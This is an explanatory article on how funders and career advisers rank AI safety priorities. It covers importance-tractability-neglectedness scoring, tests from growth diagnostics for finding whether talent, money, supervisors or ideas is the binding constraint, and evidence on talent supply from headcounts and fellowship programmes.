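# Does the ranking of AI safety priorities depend on whether talent or tractability is the binding constraint?

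## What an AI safety priority list ranks and how its items are scored

AI safety is the study of how to keep artificial intelligence from causing serious harm through accidents, misuse, or systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend. Much of the work is technical. Researchers test models for dangerous abilities (evaluations), look inside neural networks to learn how they produce their outputs (interpretability), train models to act as their developers intend (alignment) and protect them from theft. Governance covers the laws, standards and company rules that apply to AI. The nearest thing to an official overview is the International AI Safety Report. Its second edition drew on more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, according to PR Newswire's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026). CADE's *Second International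 AI Safety Report 2026 warns of expanding capabilities* says that tests before release do not always predict how a model behaves in use, and that the experts recommend layers of safeguards. Because no single fix is available, many lines of work compete for the same people and money.

A priority list ranks those lines of work, or the things they need, by how much good extra effort on each would do. Funders use such lists to choose grants. Coefficient Giving, a large philanthropic funder called Open Philanthropy until late 2025, gave more than $150 million in technical AI safety grants that year. Junior grantmakers on its technical AI safety team write up possible projects under the headings of importance, neglectedness and tractability, according to a MATS fellowship advertisement, *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*. The funder had earlier published a list of research areas in Open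 Philanthropy's *A Call for AI Safety Research*, with roughly $40 million to spend on them over five months.

Career advisers make priority lists for people deciding what to work on. The best known comes from 80,000 Hours, a charity that has put risks from AI at the top of its ranking of world problems since 2016. Survey researchers make lists for funders and for scientists choosing an agenda. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues had 53 specialists rate areas from a list of 105 in *Expert Survey* (2025), because existing overviews of the field described research directions without ranking them.

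### Problems to solve and resources to add

Many lists mix problems or areas of work, such as evaluations, interpretability, security and governance, with resources, such as researchers, money, ideas and managers. O'Brien and colleagues recommend both. They advise funders to pay for dangerous-capability evaluations, oversight tools and test beds for groups of AI agents over the next two years, and for larger programmes in AI-specific security in the years after that. The same table has a lower row of "enablers": talent programmes, subsidised access to the most advanced models, and signals from governments about which research is missing. A funder cannot tell from the table whether a talent programme is a better use of a grant than an evaluation project.

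80,000 Hours had the same difficulty with three "meta" problems and removed them from its ranking: building the effective altruism movement, improving how institutions make decisions, and research into global priorities. *Updates to our list of the world's most pressing problems* (2025) explains that each is a way of getting better at solving other problems, and that the staff had never known quite how to rank them against those problems. The charity still thinks the work is valuable and covers it in its career reviews.

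Another approach is to stop treating problems and resources as rival entries. An extra researcher does good only by working on some problem, and a problem deserves more attention only in the sense that one more researcher or dollar would do more there than elsewhere. Problems and resources can therefore be arranged in a grid, with problems down the side and resources along the top. Each cell holds a marginal value, which is the good done by one more unit of that resource on that problem, given what is already there. Ranking problems means comparing the cells in a column, while ranking bottlenecks means comparing the cells in a row. The order of the problems may differ between columns, and if it does, their ranking depends on which resource the reader has to give.

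For the resource side, 80,000 Hours drew up a list in 2018 that is finer than the usual contrast of talent and money. 80,000 Hours' *Think twice before talking about ‘talent gaps’* defines a bottleneck as the resource a field most needs in order to make progress, and distinguishes eight categories:

- funding, from donations or fundraising
- insights, meaning new ideas about how to solve the problem
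- awareness and support, which grow with the number of people who care about the problem and with their influence
- political capital, or the power in politics that the cause can draw on
- coordination, or how well the existing resources work together
- community building, which is finding other people who want to work on the issue
- logistics and operations, the ability to deliver programmes at scale
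- leadership and management, the ability to form concrete plans and carry them out with the resources at hand

The article's main point is that fields are usually short of people with particular skills rather than talented people in general, and that more unusual skill profiles are harder to hire for. Its list therefore doesn't include "talent" as an item. For AI, it listed machine-learning researchers capable of field-defining work, people who could run a nonprofit of under 50 staff, researchers able to bring order to questions that don't yet have a settled method, and policy experts positioned to hold influential government posts. It also treats bottlenecks as a matter of degree, so a field can be short of several things at once, and a donation can still be useful where hiring is the tighter limit.

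### The formula and where it comes from

To fill in a cell of the grid directly, someone would have to say how much good another million dollars of interpretability research would do. Few people can. The usual method splits the question into importance, tractability and neglectedness. According to EA Forum's *ITN framework*, Holden Karnofsky devised the method around 2013 at GiveWell Labs, the forerunner of Open Philanthropy, and Owen Cotton-Barratt worked out a quantitative version in late 2014, which 80,000 Hours adopted. It multiplies three ratios:

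Good done per extra dollar = (good done / % of problem solved) × (% of problem solved / % increase in resources) × (% increase in resources / extra dollar)

The first ratio is importance, the second is tractability, and the third is neglectedness. Multiplying them cancels the percentages and leaves the good done per extra dollar. Replacing the dollar with a person or an hour of research gives the value of an extra person or hour.

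The split is easier to understand from a curve. Let p(r) be the share of a problem that the world solves with total resources r, so that p runs from 0 to 1. Let I be the good done by solving all of it, and R the resources now going in. One more dollar moves the world a little way along the curve, and the good it does is I × p′(R), where p′(R) is the slope of the curve at the present level. Multiply and divide by R:

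I × p′(R) = I × [R × p′(R)] × [1/R]

The middle bracket is tractability, the share of the problem solved per proportional increase in resources. The last bracket is neglectedness, because a dollar is a large proportional increase when R is small.

The middle term, tractability, depends on the shape of the returns curve. If returns are logarithmic, so that p(r) rises by the same amount with every doubling of r, then R × p′(R) is constant. Tractability then stays fixed as a field grows, and the value of an extra dollar is inversely proportional to the money already there, so a field with ten times the funding offers a tenth of the marginal value. The method fits this case best. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* accordingly scores tractability by the fraction of the remaining problem that would be solved if direct effort on it doubled.

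Take two invented research areas.

| | Area A | Area B |
|---|---|---|
| Good done by solving all of it | 1,000 units | 300 units |
| Share solved by doubling resources | 4% | 2% |
| Current spending per year | $50 million | $5 million |
| Good done per extra $1 million, averaged over the doubling | 0.8 units | 1.2 units |

Doubling A costs $50 million and yields 40 units; doubling B costs $5 million and yields 6. B yields more per dollar, although it is smaller and harder, because it receives so little money. If A employs 100 researchers and B employs 50, and doubling the headcount would solve the same 4% and 2%, an extra researcher is worth 0.4 units in A and 0.12 in B. The order reverses because A has more money per researcher than B.

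In practice, 80,000 Hours scores each term on a logarithmic scale, where two extra points mean a factor of ten, and adds the scores instead of multiplying raw numbers. Its staff are reasonably confident in a ranking when the gap is four points (a hundredfold difference) or more, and consider a gap of three or less a close call. By that standard, the table above doesn't support a confident ranking, since B's lead over A in money is about a third of a point. A scale built to compare malaria with land-use reform may be too coarse to rank evaluations against interpretability.

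The scoring rules also assume that money can buy missing staff. They score neglectedness on two scales, one for annual spending and one for full-time staff, and use the lower score when the two differ, on the reasoning that this is where most of the resources are. A problem with $1 billion a year and 1,000 staff scores 4 on money and 6 on people, so it gets a 4. If money can't buy the missing staff, the rule hides a shortage that a career adviser would want to know about.

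All three terms have to describe the same problem, and it is easy to break this condition without noticing. Lizka's *ITN 201 pitfalls in ITN BOTECs* (a BOTEC is a back-of-the-envelope calculation) warns against using a broad mission to estimate importance and a narrow job description to estimate neglectedness. In AI safety, 80,000 Hours counts fewer than 10,000 people working to reduce risks from AI worldwide, while its *How we rank the world’s most pressing problems (and why)* puts the number working on alignment and control at around 1,000. Combining the importance of all AI risk with the smaller headcount could inflate the result up to tenfold.

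Many entries on AI safety lists are approaches rather than problems. Lizka doubts that any amount of spending on technical alignment research could reduce the risk from rogue AI to about zero. If that is right, the importance of alignment research is the largest share of the risk it could remove, rather than the whole risk. The same correction applies to evaluations, because they can reveal a dangerous ability but someone else has to act on the finding.

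### If you know all three terms, why split them?

John Halstead, writing in 2019 about work at the charity adviser Founders Pledge, objected that the formula defeats its own purpose. People use importance, tractability and neglectedness when they cannot estimate marginal value directly, but on these definitions, anyone who knows all three can already calculate marginal value by multiplying them. Importance and the share of the problem that an extra million dollars would solve are enough, so neglectedness does not need to be assessed separately.

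Halstead's remedy was to define tractability as the share of the problem solved per marginal unit of resources, which is p′(R). Neglectedness then becomes one of several influences on tractability. The resulting procedure is looser than adding up scores. The analyst first ranks problems by the ratio of importance to current resources, then considers what else makes progress easy or hard, such as political opposition, economic incentives and the amount of coordination required, and finally judges whether those differences are large enough to change the initial order. Halstead thought such a method could support only a coarse ranking, and he preferred to estimate marginal value directly where possible.

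*Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* gives nearly the same definitions but suggests the term "crowdedness" for the amount of resources already committed, since "neglected" in ordinary speech implies that people have been wrong to ignore something. The survey by O'Brien and colleagues also fits this pattern. Its tractability question asked about a fixed sum of $10 million, and its overall score is importance times tractability. The score doesn't need a separate term for neglectedness, because respondents judging what $10 million would achieve must already allow for what others spend.

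Defenders of the three-way split reply that the separate questions are easier to answer. Most people have no idea how much good $1,000 would do in technical AI safety, but they can at least start to estimate how good it would be to solve the problem, how much money now goes into it, and how much of it would be solved by doubling that money. 80,000 Hours gives the same reason for splitting the quantity up. Sceptics respond that the effect of doubling the money is no easier to estimate than the effect of adding another million dollars, because both estimates require a view of what the whole solution would cost.

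Both sides are partly right, but about different terms. Current spending is more or less a matter of record, and people can argue about importance without knowing anything about budgets. Scoring the two separately makes a mistake in either one easier to see. Tractability is a judgement however the question is framed, and 80,000 Hours says it is typically the hardest of the three terms to score.

A poor tractability estimate does more damage when the items being ranked are similar in other respects. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that tractability varies less than one might expect. Assuming logarithmic returns, a problem ten times less tractable than usual needs ten doublings of resources, a roughly thousandfold increase, to make the progress an ordinary problem makes with one. Few solvable problems are that difficult. The 80,000 Hours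 scale for importance spans eight orders of magnitude, so a rough guess at tractability may be good enough for comparing all the world's problems. Research areas within AI safety probably differ much less in importance and funding, so an error of even a factor of ten in tractability could by itself determine their order.

### When returns do not diminish

Another criticism is that the method gives too much weight to neglectedness. Having fewer people on a problem leaves better opportunities for the next person only if people take the best ones first. *Against neglectedness* lists cases where this may not hold. Groundwork can make later work more productive. Very large problems have so many opportunities that returns fall slowly. And some problems yield no benefit until they are completely solved, such as developing a vaccine, eradicating a disease, or designing a safe AI if any remaining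 flaw could still be disastrous. If such a problem takes a fixed number of hours of work, each hour contributes equally, regardless of how many people came before.

*Responding to various criticisms of the ITN framework*, a draft from October 2025, replies that the formula is only the chain rule of calculus, which holds for a curve of any shape. That is correct, but it is only a partial defence, because people can still misuse the formula by scoring each term in isolation. Suppose returns are constant, and every $1 million solves 0.1% of a problem however much others have spent. Doubling the spending then solves 1% of the problem in an area with $10 million and 10% in an area with $100 million. The smaller area is ten times more neglected but ten times less tractable, so the two should come out equal. A scorer who looks up the spending but misses the difference in tractability, giving both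 areas the same middling score for it, will overrate the smaller one tenfold.

The all-or-nothing case is a weaker objection than it first appears, because nobody knows how much work a safe design requires. If one's guesses about the required total are spread evenly across orders of magnitude, the chance that the next dollar completes the job is inversely proportional to the amount already spent. Cotton-Barratt uses this form in a model of when to fund research, where the marginal chance of success is k/z, with k a constant and z the total invested so far. Expected returns are then logarithmic, even though the problem yields no benefit until it is solved. The objection still holds where people have a fair idea of how much work remains. The 80,000 Hours scale uses annual spending rather than the total to date, and the two measures can diverge when a field grows quickly.

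80,000 Hours holds that problem areas normally have diminishing returns, most likely logarithmic, and expects increasing returns mainly within single organisations. It counts neglect in a problem's favour only if other people have passed the problem over for bad reasons. The EA Forum describes a variant by Will MacAskill, Teruji Thomas and Aron Vallinder that doesn't require scorers to assume a particular returns curve. It replaces neglectedness with "leverage", meaning how existing work affects the value of additional work, and can also be used when returns are constant or increasing.

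### What a list has to state

Even with sound estimates, a ranking holds only for a particular decision, and its makers have to say which one, starting with whose decision it is. 80,000 Hours writes for individuals choosing a career, and says its list would have to be totally different if everyone followed its advice. It also thinks a person may have 100 times the impact in an opportunity that fits them better, which is more than most gaps between neighbouring entries. A funder or a large community has to spread its effort, moving on from an area once further effort would do more good elsewhere. For the same reason, *Formalizing the cause prioritization framework* recommends saying that a cause has the highest priority "given current funding levels". Its example is AI risk, which might have offered the best marginal value in 2013 and less after OpenAI was funded.

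The size of the extra resource also matters, because a large grant moves a small field far along its curve of diminishing returns. With logarithmic returns in areas A and B, a $1 million grant does about 1.6 units of good in B and 1.1 in A, but a $10 million grant does about 9.5 in B and 10.5 in A, so the order reverses. If the funder could divide the $10 million, the best split would be about $3.5 million to B and the rest to A, and a ranking of the two areas can't express that. Real sums vary at least this much. *Request for Proposal, Science of Trustworthy AI (2026)* (2026), a notice of a funding call by the philanthropy Schmidt Sciences, lists one tier of grants up to $1 million and another from $1 million to more than $5 million.

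Priority lists also differ in their time horizon. O'Brien and colleagues asked what $10 million would achieve over two years, and they acknowledge that this disadvantages research that takes longer to produce results, however much it might matter in the end. Organisations that report a skill shortage usually mean the next year or so, as 80,000 Hours points out, while someone deciding what to train for should think 5 to 20 years ahead. Even an accurate list of this year's vacancies is therefore little help to a first-year student trying to predict which skills will be scarce by the time they have them.

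## How to tell which constraint is binding

People who call AI safety "talent-constrained" or "funding-constrained" may be making either of two claims. The stricter one is that talent or funding is the binding constraint, meaning the only input that would raise output if there were more of it. Suppose every item on a factory line passes through three machines, which can handle 50, 80 and 120 items an hour. The line produces 50 an hour. Speeding up the second or third machine wouldn't change that, but speeding up the first would raise output one for one until it reached 80, where the second machine would become a limit as well.

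Extra effort away from the bottleneck can even make things worse. The manager of one crop survey had 25 full-time staff collecting data from farmers and was far behind on the reports that used the data. The manager came to see that telling all 25 collectors to stop for two months was a better remedy than working harder.

In the loose sense, more of any input would help, and the binding constraint is the input with the highest marginal value. The shadow price, which is the gain in output from one more unit of a scarce resource, whatever its market price, covers both senses. On the factory line, capacity has a shadow price of one item per hour at the slowest machine and zero at the other two. In a research field, every input probably has a shadow price above zero.

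The loose sense also requires an exchange rate between inputs. Suppose an extra researcher produces 3 units of progress a year, and an extra $1 million of computing power for the existing staff produces 10. If it costs $200,000 a year to find, train and pay a researcher, $1 million buys five researchers and 15 units of progress, so researchers are the tighter constraint. If it costs $500,000, $1 million buys two researchers and 6 units, so computing power is tighter. The strict sense doesn't require an exchange rate, because a shadow price of zero is zero in any unit.

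### Is the loose claim worth making?

This distinction came up in an online argument about whether the field lacks people or money. One participant objected that more funding and more talent would each get more work done, unlike on a factory line, where a single bottleneck limits output. On this view, people who call the field constrained can only mean that output responds more to one input than to the others, and they should offer more evidence for that than they do. The participant also gave a reason to expect the marginal values to be close. Funders divide their money between field-building (training, mentoring and placing new researchers) and research itself. If field-building offered better returns, a sensible funder would move money into it until the advantage disappeared.

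Another participant replied that the same mathematics covers both cases. In an optimisation problem with several constraints, each constraint has a shadow price, and the factory is the special case where all but one are zero. Practical problems often come close to that case, with a few constraints that have large shadow prices and are still real constraints even though many others have small ones.

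The reply shows that the concept is still usable, but it gives no reason to think that the shadow prices in AI safety are far apart. The argument about funders works only if they can turn money into whatever is scarce, and 80,000 Hours describes a period when they couldn't. Large funders, especially Open Philanthropy, entered the charity's priority areas from 2014 onwards. Demand for people in certain key positions rose faster than the number of people able to fill them could, and the shortage remained in 2018.

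Even if funders adjusted their spending perfectly, they would equalise only the return per dollar. Suppose it costs funders $2 million to produce one more senior researcher, and they keep doing so until the last $2 million achieves as much there as it would anywhere else. One more senior researcher is then worth $2 million of other spending. A person who could become one without that help has a strong reason to do it, but a funder has no reason to favour training over research. The field can therefore be short of senior people from a career adviser's point of view but not from a funder's.

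### Defining a shortage by the next hire

In 2018, 80,000 Hours reported a definition that avoids the exchange-rate problem by comparing two ways the same person could contribute. By this definition, an organisation is talent-constrained when someone who could take a reasonably important job there would typically contribute more to it by taking the job than by earning to give (keeping a well-paid job elsewhere and donating part of the salary).

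The charity notes in a footnote that the definition has a flaw. One organisation might need a chief operating officer and another a community organiser. Both have enough money, and each hire would add as much value as a $150,000 donation (all figures here are invented). The operating officer could earn enough elsewhere to donate $200,000 a year, and the organiser enough to donate $20,000. By the definition, only the second organisation is talent-constrained, although both need their hires equally, because the definition partly measures what outside employers pay.

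According to the same article, shortages are of specific skills, which means that a diagnosis has to name the role. The article also describes how an organisation can be short of both people and money. For example, it might have a simple model that it could expand with little management, but only by hiring expensive staff with a rare skill that is hard to measure. An organisation can also be short of neither, as several reported in the charity's 2018 survey. They may be limited by management capacity, the burden of coordinating staff, or insight into their own plans.

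An organisation can reject most of its applicants and still be short of people. 80,000 Hours says a typical application process accepts 1–10% of applicants, so an organisation three times as keen to hire as the average would still accept only 3–30%. Organisations can also value their current staff highly without hiring being their top priority. Those in the survey would have paid a lot to keep their recent hires, but a new hiring round brings costs, delays and the risk of a poor choice, all of which reduce the value of the next hire.

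### Growth diagnostics

Development economists have worked on a similar problem for longer. A poor country usually has many problems at once, and its government can fix only a few. In *Growth Diagnostics*, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) objected to giving such governments a long list of reforms. They proposed starting with the constraints that hold back growth most.

Their starting point is a set of distortions, such as taxes, missing markets or weak property rights, each of which opens a gap between what an activity is worth to society and what it is worth to the people who carry it out. Each distortion has a multiplier, written λ, which is the shadow price of that constraint. In outline:

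Gain from relaxing constraint j = λⱼ + knock-on effects through all the other constraints

The knock-on effects can be negative. Suppose a country protects both its steelmakers and its carmakers with tariffs. Cutting the steel tariff brings a direct gain, but cheaper steel also encourages more car production, which protection has already pushed too high. If the distortion in cars is severe enough, the country ends up worse off. Something similar could happen in AI safety if a new training programme took senior researchers away from more valuable research.

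Because nobody can work out most of these interactions in advance, Hausmann and colleagues advise choosing the reforms with the largest λ. Side effects are less likely to cancel a large direct gain. They reject the simpler rule of attacking the largest distortion, since it may do little harm. For example, a very high tax on foreign borrowing hardly matters where firms don't want to invest anyway. Similarly, the AI safety role with the most vacancies may not be the one where a hire would do the most good.

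To find the large λs, the analyst works down a decision tree. Private investment may be low because returns are low, because investors can't keep enough of the returns, or because finance costs too much. Once the evidence favours one branch, the analyst looks for the distortion behind it. Rodrik (2013), in *The Why and How of Growth Diagnostics*, contrasts Brazil, where capital was expensive, with El Salvador, where investors had too little incentive to try new products. A better business climate would not have helped Brazil much, and where saving is the limit it may do damage, since it makes more firms want to borrow and raises interest rates. Similarly, extra grants to a field short of supervisors could raise supervisors' pay without producing much more supervision.

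The tree also helps with a common muddle about AI safety, in which one person says the field needs better researchers and another answers that it is really short of money. The second person argues that more money would uncover more excellent researchers by paying for longer trials. Nobody knows in advance who the best 20 researchers will be. Such people have historically taken about five years to reveal themselves, and may take ten, but the field usually supports newcomers for only one or two. On this view, excellent researchers are the scarce input, and lack of money is the reason they are scarce. The two people therefore agree about the branch of the tree and differ only about the cause of the shortage. Rodrik makes the related point that the best remedy may lie in an area that did not look like the binding constraint.

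### Four tests

*Doing Growth Diagnostics in Practice* (Hausmann, Klinger and Wagner, 2008) is a guide to carrying out such a diagnosis. *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* (Santos and Hani, 2021) states the guide's four tests clearly and applies them to the skills of a country's workforce, which is the application closest to AI safety.

**A high shadow price.** If skilled workers are scarce, employers should pay a premium for them. Economists usually estimate the premium with a Mincer regression, named after the economist Jacob Mincer:

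log(income) = a + b × years of schooling + c × years of experience + error

The coefficient b is roughly the percentage by which pay rises with each extra year of schooling. Estimates centre on 5–8% and range from 1% to 20%.

Pay is more informative when considered alongside unemployment. If graduates earn a high premium and few of them are out of work, Santos and Hani infer that the country has too few skilled people. A low premium with many unemployed graduates suggests that there are more graduates than jobs for them. A high premium with many unemployed graduates may mean that their training is poor or that the right people aren't reaching the right employers. If the premium is high and the unemployed are people without degrees, something may be stopping them from getting an education. AI safety could fit the third pattern, with high pay for a few and many trained people without posts.

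A low level of skill alone does not pass the price test. In Chiapas, Mexico's poorest state, the average worker had 2.2 fewer years of schooling in 2010 than the average Mexican worker. But workers in Chiapas also earned 35.8% less than workers elsewhere in Mexico with the same schooling, experience, sex and ethnic origin, and differences in school quality did not explain the gap. Something besides a lack of skills seems to have kept pay down, and more schooling alone would not have removed it.

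Salaries in AI safety are an unreliable guide to the shadow price, because they can be modest even when there is a shortage. 80,000 Hours gives the example of an organisation with ten equally paid staff that offers 10% more to attract one more person. It gives existing staff the same raise out of fairness, so hiring that person costs about twice the old salary. The organisation could therefore value an extra researcher at nearly twice what it pays its staff and still decide against the raise.

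Relaxing a binding constraint should bring more investment or growth. After 1970, schooling expanded much more in Ghana than in Thailand, yet income per person grew rapidly in Thailand and stagnated in Ghana. A lack of schooling was therefore probably not the main constraint on Ghana's growth.

One person in the online argument about AI safety ran this test as a thought experiment. They doubted that the field would change dramatically if MATS, a programme that trains new AI safety researchers, took 1,000 people instead of about 100, but thought that a tenfold increase in the budgets of two grant-making funds would transform it. Someone else agreed about the budgets, especially if the funds also gained more staff to assess grants. The comparison is suggestive, but the two increases would not cost the same, and the effect of a tenfold increase is a poor guide to the value of one more researcher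 or dollar. The effects of real changes in cohort sizes or budgets would be better evidence.

One sign that a constraint is binding is that people try to get round it. Firms that can't hire skilled workers may train their own or bring them in from abroad. Santos and Hani see a strong sign of inadequate local skills when foreigners hold a large share of skilled jobs and skilled locals have low pay or low employment. Safety organisations that hire software engineers with no background in safety and train them on the job may be doing something similar, although they may simply prefer engineers.

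**If an input is scarce, the activities that need it least should do best.** Economists call this test "camels and hippos", because deserts, where water is scarce, have camels and no hippos. If skilled workers are scarce, industries that use few of them should account for more of a country's exports and jobs than industries that depend on them. In AI safety, a shortage of supervisors should favour projects that junior staff can finish from clear instructions.

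### Can anything be made to look binding?

Hausmann, quoted in the forum post *what do people make of growth diagnostics*, describes the method as a differential diagnosis in which each combination of constraints must produce distinct symptoms. The symptoms of a skills constraint often aren't distinct. Santos and Hani expect very high employment among skilled people if skills are scarce, but they add that high unemployment doesn't rule out a skills constraint, because employers may be turning down graduates whose education was poor. An analyst who already believes in a skills shortage can therefore find support in either result. People in AI safety do the same when they interpret a shortage of applicants as a lack of talent and a glut of applicants as a lack of the right talent.

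Rodrik concedes that the signals depend on the analyst's model of the economy and that nobody can be sure of having found the right constraint. The defence is that the framework improves debate by requiring anyone who recommends a reform to say which constraint it presumes and give evidence for that constraint. This is a good reason to use the method in a debate between funders, but a weaker reason to trust one analyst's verdict.

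Santos and Hani insist that a constraint is binding only relative to other inputs, so an analyst must examine those too. A survey that covers only hiring can't establish that talent is the binding constraint, however severe the hiring problems it finds. Rodrik adds that a constant cannot explain a change, so if research progress slows in a year when supervision is no scarcer than before, scarce supervision is a poor explanation. The analyst should also look for observations that would distinguish between rival diagnoses, and decide what would count against each before collecting the data.

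### What each shortage would look like in AI safety

The table gives the predicted results of the four tests for each of four possible shortages. Each prediction assumes that the other three inputs are in reasonable supply.

| Shortage | Shadow price | What raises output | Attempts to get round it | Work that does best |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers | Funded posts with supervision stay empty despite good offers | Larger training cohorts soon lead to more completed research | Employers recruit from other fields, train on the job and automate tasks | Projects that need much computing power and few staff |
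| Senior supervisors | Pay rises steeply with seniority; training programmes compete for mentors | One new research lead makes several juniors productive, while more juniors alone add little | Groups share a mentor; juniors supervise one another or lead teams early | Well-specified projects that juniors can finish alone |
| Money | Funders reject proposals they consider good; employers turn away people they would like to hire | New grants quickly lead to more good research | Researchers work unpaid or part-time, or take jobs at AI companies | Cheap theoretical work, and teams with a wealthy parent company |
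| Workable ideas | Money goes unspent for lack of good proposals; funders compete for people with new research plans | More staff and money produce more papers but little progress, while one new method sets off a burst of it | Funders offer prizes and open calls; researchers borrow methods from other fields | Areas with established methods and clear measures of success |

Rejected applicants are probably the most visible but least informative sign of which constraint is binding. An employer might reject them because it can't afford them, because nobody has time to supervise them, or because they lack the skill it needs. It is more useful to ask the employer what it would do with another $500,000. If it would hire people it has already interviewed, it is short of money. If it would reopen the search, it needs skills it hasn't found. If it would leave the money in the bank, it probably lacks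 managers or a plan.

The same question applies to funders. *Alignment Grantmaking is Funding-Limited Right Now* reports secondhand that the Long-Term Future Fund, which supports individual researchers among others, lacked the money for all the grants it wanted to make. That is the clearest symptom of a money shortage, at least for that fund at that time. Others in the field have held that grantmakers mostly lack projects worth funding, which would put the shortage in the last row. A third explanation is that funders have the money but can't give it away quickly enough. To an applicant this looks the same as a lack of money, but the shortage is of people who can judge grants, and a larger endowment would not fix it.

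There may also be no single binding constraint among the four shortages in the table. If their shadow prices are close together, the symptoms will be mixed and mild. The symptoms will also be mixed if different areas lack different things, for instance if evaluations need engineers while theoretical alignment needs ideas. In that case, each area needs its own diagnosis, because an average across areas would not describe any of them accurately.

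### Why tractability cannot be the shortage

Tractability is not in the table because it is a measure of how much progress a given amount of effort produces, not an input. A funder can pay for another researcher or another year of computing, but tractability doesn't come in units that a funder could buy.

The point is easier to see in symbols. Suppose the share of a problem solved, p, depends on several inputs x₁, x₂ and so on, such as researchers and computing power. The shadow price of input i, measured in progress on that problem, is λᵢ, the extra share of the problem that one more unit of it would solve. Now increase every input by the same small percentage. The progress made, per proportional increase, is:

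Tractability = x₁λ₁ + x₂λ₂ + …

Each term is the amount of an input multiplied by its shadow price, λ. Whether talent is binding depends on how its λ compares with the others, whereas a problem is intractable if the weighted total of the λs is low. The same problem can be both talent-constrained and intractable.

Suppose two areas each have 100 researchers and spend $20 million a year on computing. In area C, an extra researcher would solve 0.03% of the problem and an extra $1 million of computing would solve 0.02%. Tractability is 100 × 0.03% + 20 × 0.02%, or 3.4% for a doubling of all inputs if returns stayed constant. In area D, an extra unit of either resource would solve a tenth as much, so tractability is 0.34%. An extra researcher is worth $1.5 million of computing in both areas, so they are equally short of talent. If the two problems are equally important, anyone with a researcher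 or a grant to place should still prefer C. D's low tractability doesn't show which resource to send there.

When people say that tractability is the constraint, they usually mean that more people and more money would achieve little, so the λs for those inputs in the equation are low. This may be because the equation leaves out another input. If nobody has a workable idea, for example, ideas may be the binding constraint, and more researchers or computing power may help little until someone has one. An analyst who counts only researchers and dollars will call such a problem intractable, even though one good idea could raise the value of both.

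The missing input might be a specific idea, such as a technique for a subproblem that researchers already understand. Exploratory grants are a natural response. Or it might be a research direction, meaning a way of dividing a vague problem into tasks that other people can take on. In that case the field needs the few people who can set an agenda, and a larger intake of ordinary researchers will have little to do until those people succeed. The missing input might also be time. Some work has to happen in sequence, so ten times the staff can't finish a ten-year study in one year. The remedies are to start sooner or to delay the date by which the answer is needed.

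The problem may also have no solution, in which case no input would help. Every λ is then zero and no constraint binds, so it makes sense to work on something else. From the outside, this is hard to tell apart from a severe shortage of ideas. The difference matters a great deal for setting priorities, because a missing idea may justify a large bet on exploratory research, while an insoluble problem does not.

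Restating the claim this way doesn't fully separate ideas from talent, since ideas come from people. The field is short of researchers if ten more like its current ones would soon produce the missing idea, and short of a very specific skill if only a few unusual people could. Ideas count as a separate constraint to the extent that they depend on something other than the number of researchers, such as freedom to explore, results from neighbouring fields or luck.

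## Measuring the supply of talent

Talent supply is the number of people able and willing to fill the roles a field needs, counted by role and seniority. A single total for AI safety is of little use because a policy analyst can't supervise an interpretability team. A useful estimate covers, for each role, how many people do the job now, how many enter and leave each year, and how many more people employers could hire without lowering the quality of the work.

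For junior researchers, that last number depends on the people above them:

Openings for juniors = (supervisors × juniors each can supervise) − juniors in post + juniors who leave or move up

Suppose a field has 150 supervisors who can each look after six juniors. It employs 800 juniors, of whom 200 leave or move up in a year (all figures invented). If there is money for the salaries, the field has 300 openings. If 2,000 people finish training that year, 1,700 of them find no job in the field, and training another 1,000 would only add to that number. Thirty more supervisors would create 180 more openings.

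The answer depends heavily on how many junior researchers a supervisor can handle. One contributor to a 2024 study of talent needs by MATS, the training programme, thought that each manager makes room for five to ten researchers. The invented field has 150 openings if the number is five and 900 if it is ten. Nobody seems to have measured the real figure across AI safety organisations.

### Counting people

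A September 2025 headcount of 115 organisations estimated that about 600 full-time staff worked in technical AI safety and 500 in other AI safety work, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. The figures are rough, since the compiler estimated many of them from organisations' websites. One university centre was listed with ten technical staff, but a researcher there put the number at about 18. The headcount also leaves out people who do safety work at organisations not known for it, and it doesn't give the separate figures for junior and senior staff that the formula needs.

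Training programmes now take in more people each year than that headcount found in the whole field. Most are fellowships, which typically offer about three months of mentored research. *Talent Constraints in AI Safety* (Zurek, 2026) reviewed about three years of published evidence in spring 2026 and reported that 2,000 to 2,500 people should finish research fellowships that year.

In *Where do AI Safety Fellows go?*, Clay looked up 647 current and former fellows of nine programmes that could lead straight to a job, and found that roughly 80% of alumni were still working in AI safety. If the same share of everyone finishing a programme in 2026 stayed, between 1,600 and 2,000 people would join a field that had about 1,100 staff the year before. Yet the technical workforce had been growing by only about 21% a year, which at its 2025 size meant about 130 more people a year.

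These numbers can't all be taken at face value. The headcount is probably too low, and the 80% is probably too high for fellowships in general. Clay calls the 80% preliminary. It comes from a quick sorting of profiles using AI tools and personal judgement, without a formal definition of working in AI safety. It also covers only people who mentioned their fellowship on LinkedIn, and those who have left the field may be less likely to do so. Counting fellowship places also overstates the number of people, since 11% of the fellows in the data went on to do another fellowship.

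Zurek found that many fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants. Pivotal, a research fellowship with 129 alumni, reports an acceptance rate of about 3% for itself and 1–5% for similar programmes. The rate at MATS fell from 33% in summer 2022 to 4.3% in summer 2025.

Acceptance rates overstate how hard it is to get in somewhere, because people apply to several programmes. Someone with a 3% chance at each of five programmes would have about a 14% chance of at least one offer if the decisions were independent. The true chance is probably lower for a typical applicant because programmes look for similar things, but the number of applications is still a poor measure of the number of applicants.

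It is an even poorer guide to the number of *good* applicants. *Industrializing a small field* (2026) summarises Boyd Kane's argument that fellowships reject more than 95% of qualified applicants because mentoring doesn't scale. That figure is hard to reconcile with the acceptance rates. If a programme accepts 3% of all applicants and 5% of qualified ones, then 60% of its applicants must be qualified. But Zurek also found that many fellowships accept fewer people than they have room for, which would be odd if so many applicants were qualified.

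The two claims may rest on different ideas of "qualified". A programme can have a spare desk and spare funding while none of its mentors wants to take on any of the remaining applicants. Those applicants may be able to do good research with a lot of help, but not with the little a busy mentor can give. If so, the number of qualified juniors depends on how much supervision is available.

### What employers told MATS

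The best evidence on supervision comes from MATS Research, for which John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders in the last quarter of 2025. MATS chose the organisations from its own knowledge of the field, including AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety firms, think tanks, government bodies and funders. Most of the interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance rest on a smaller sample. Teichman describes the result as a synthesis of impressions and rarely says how many interviewees a finding is based on.

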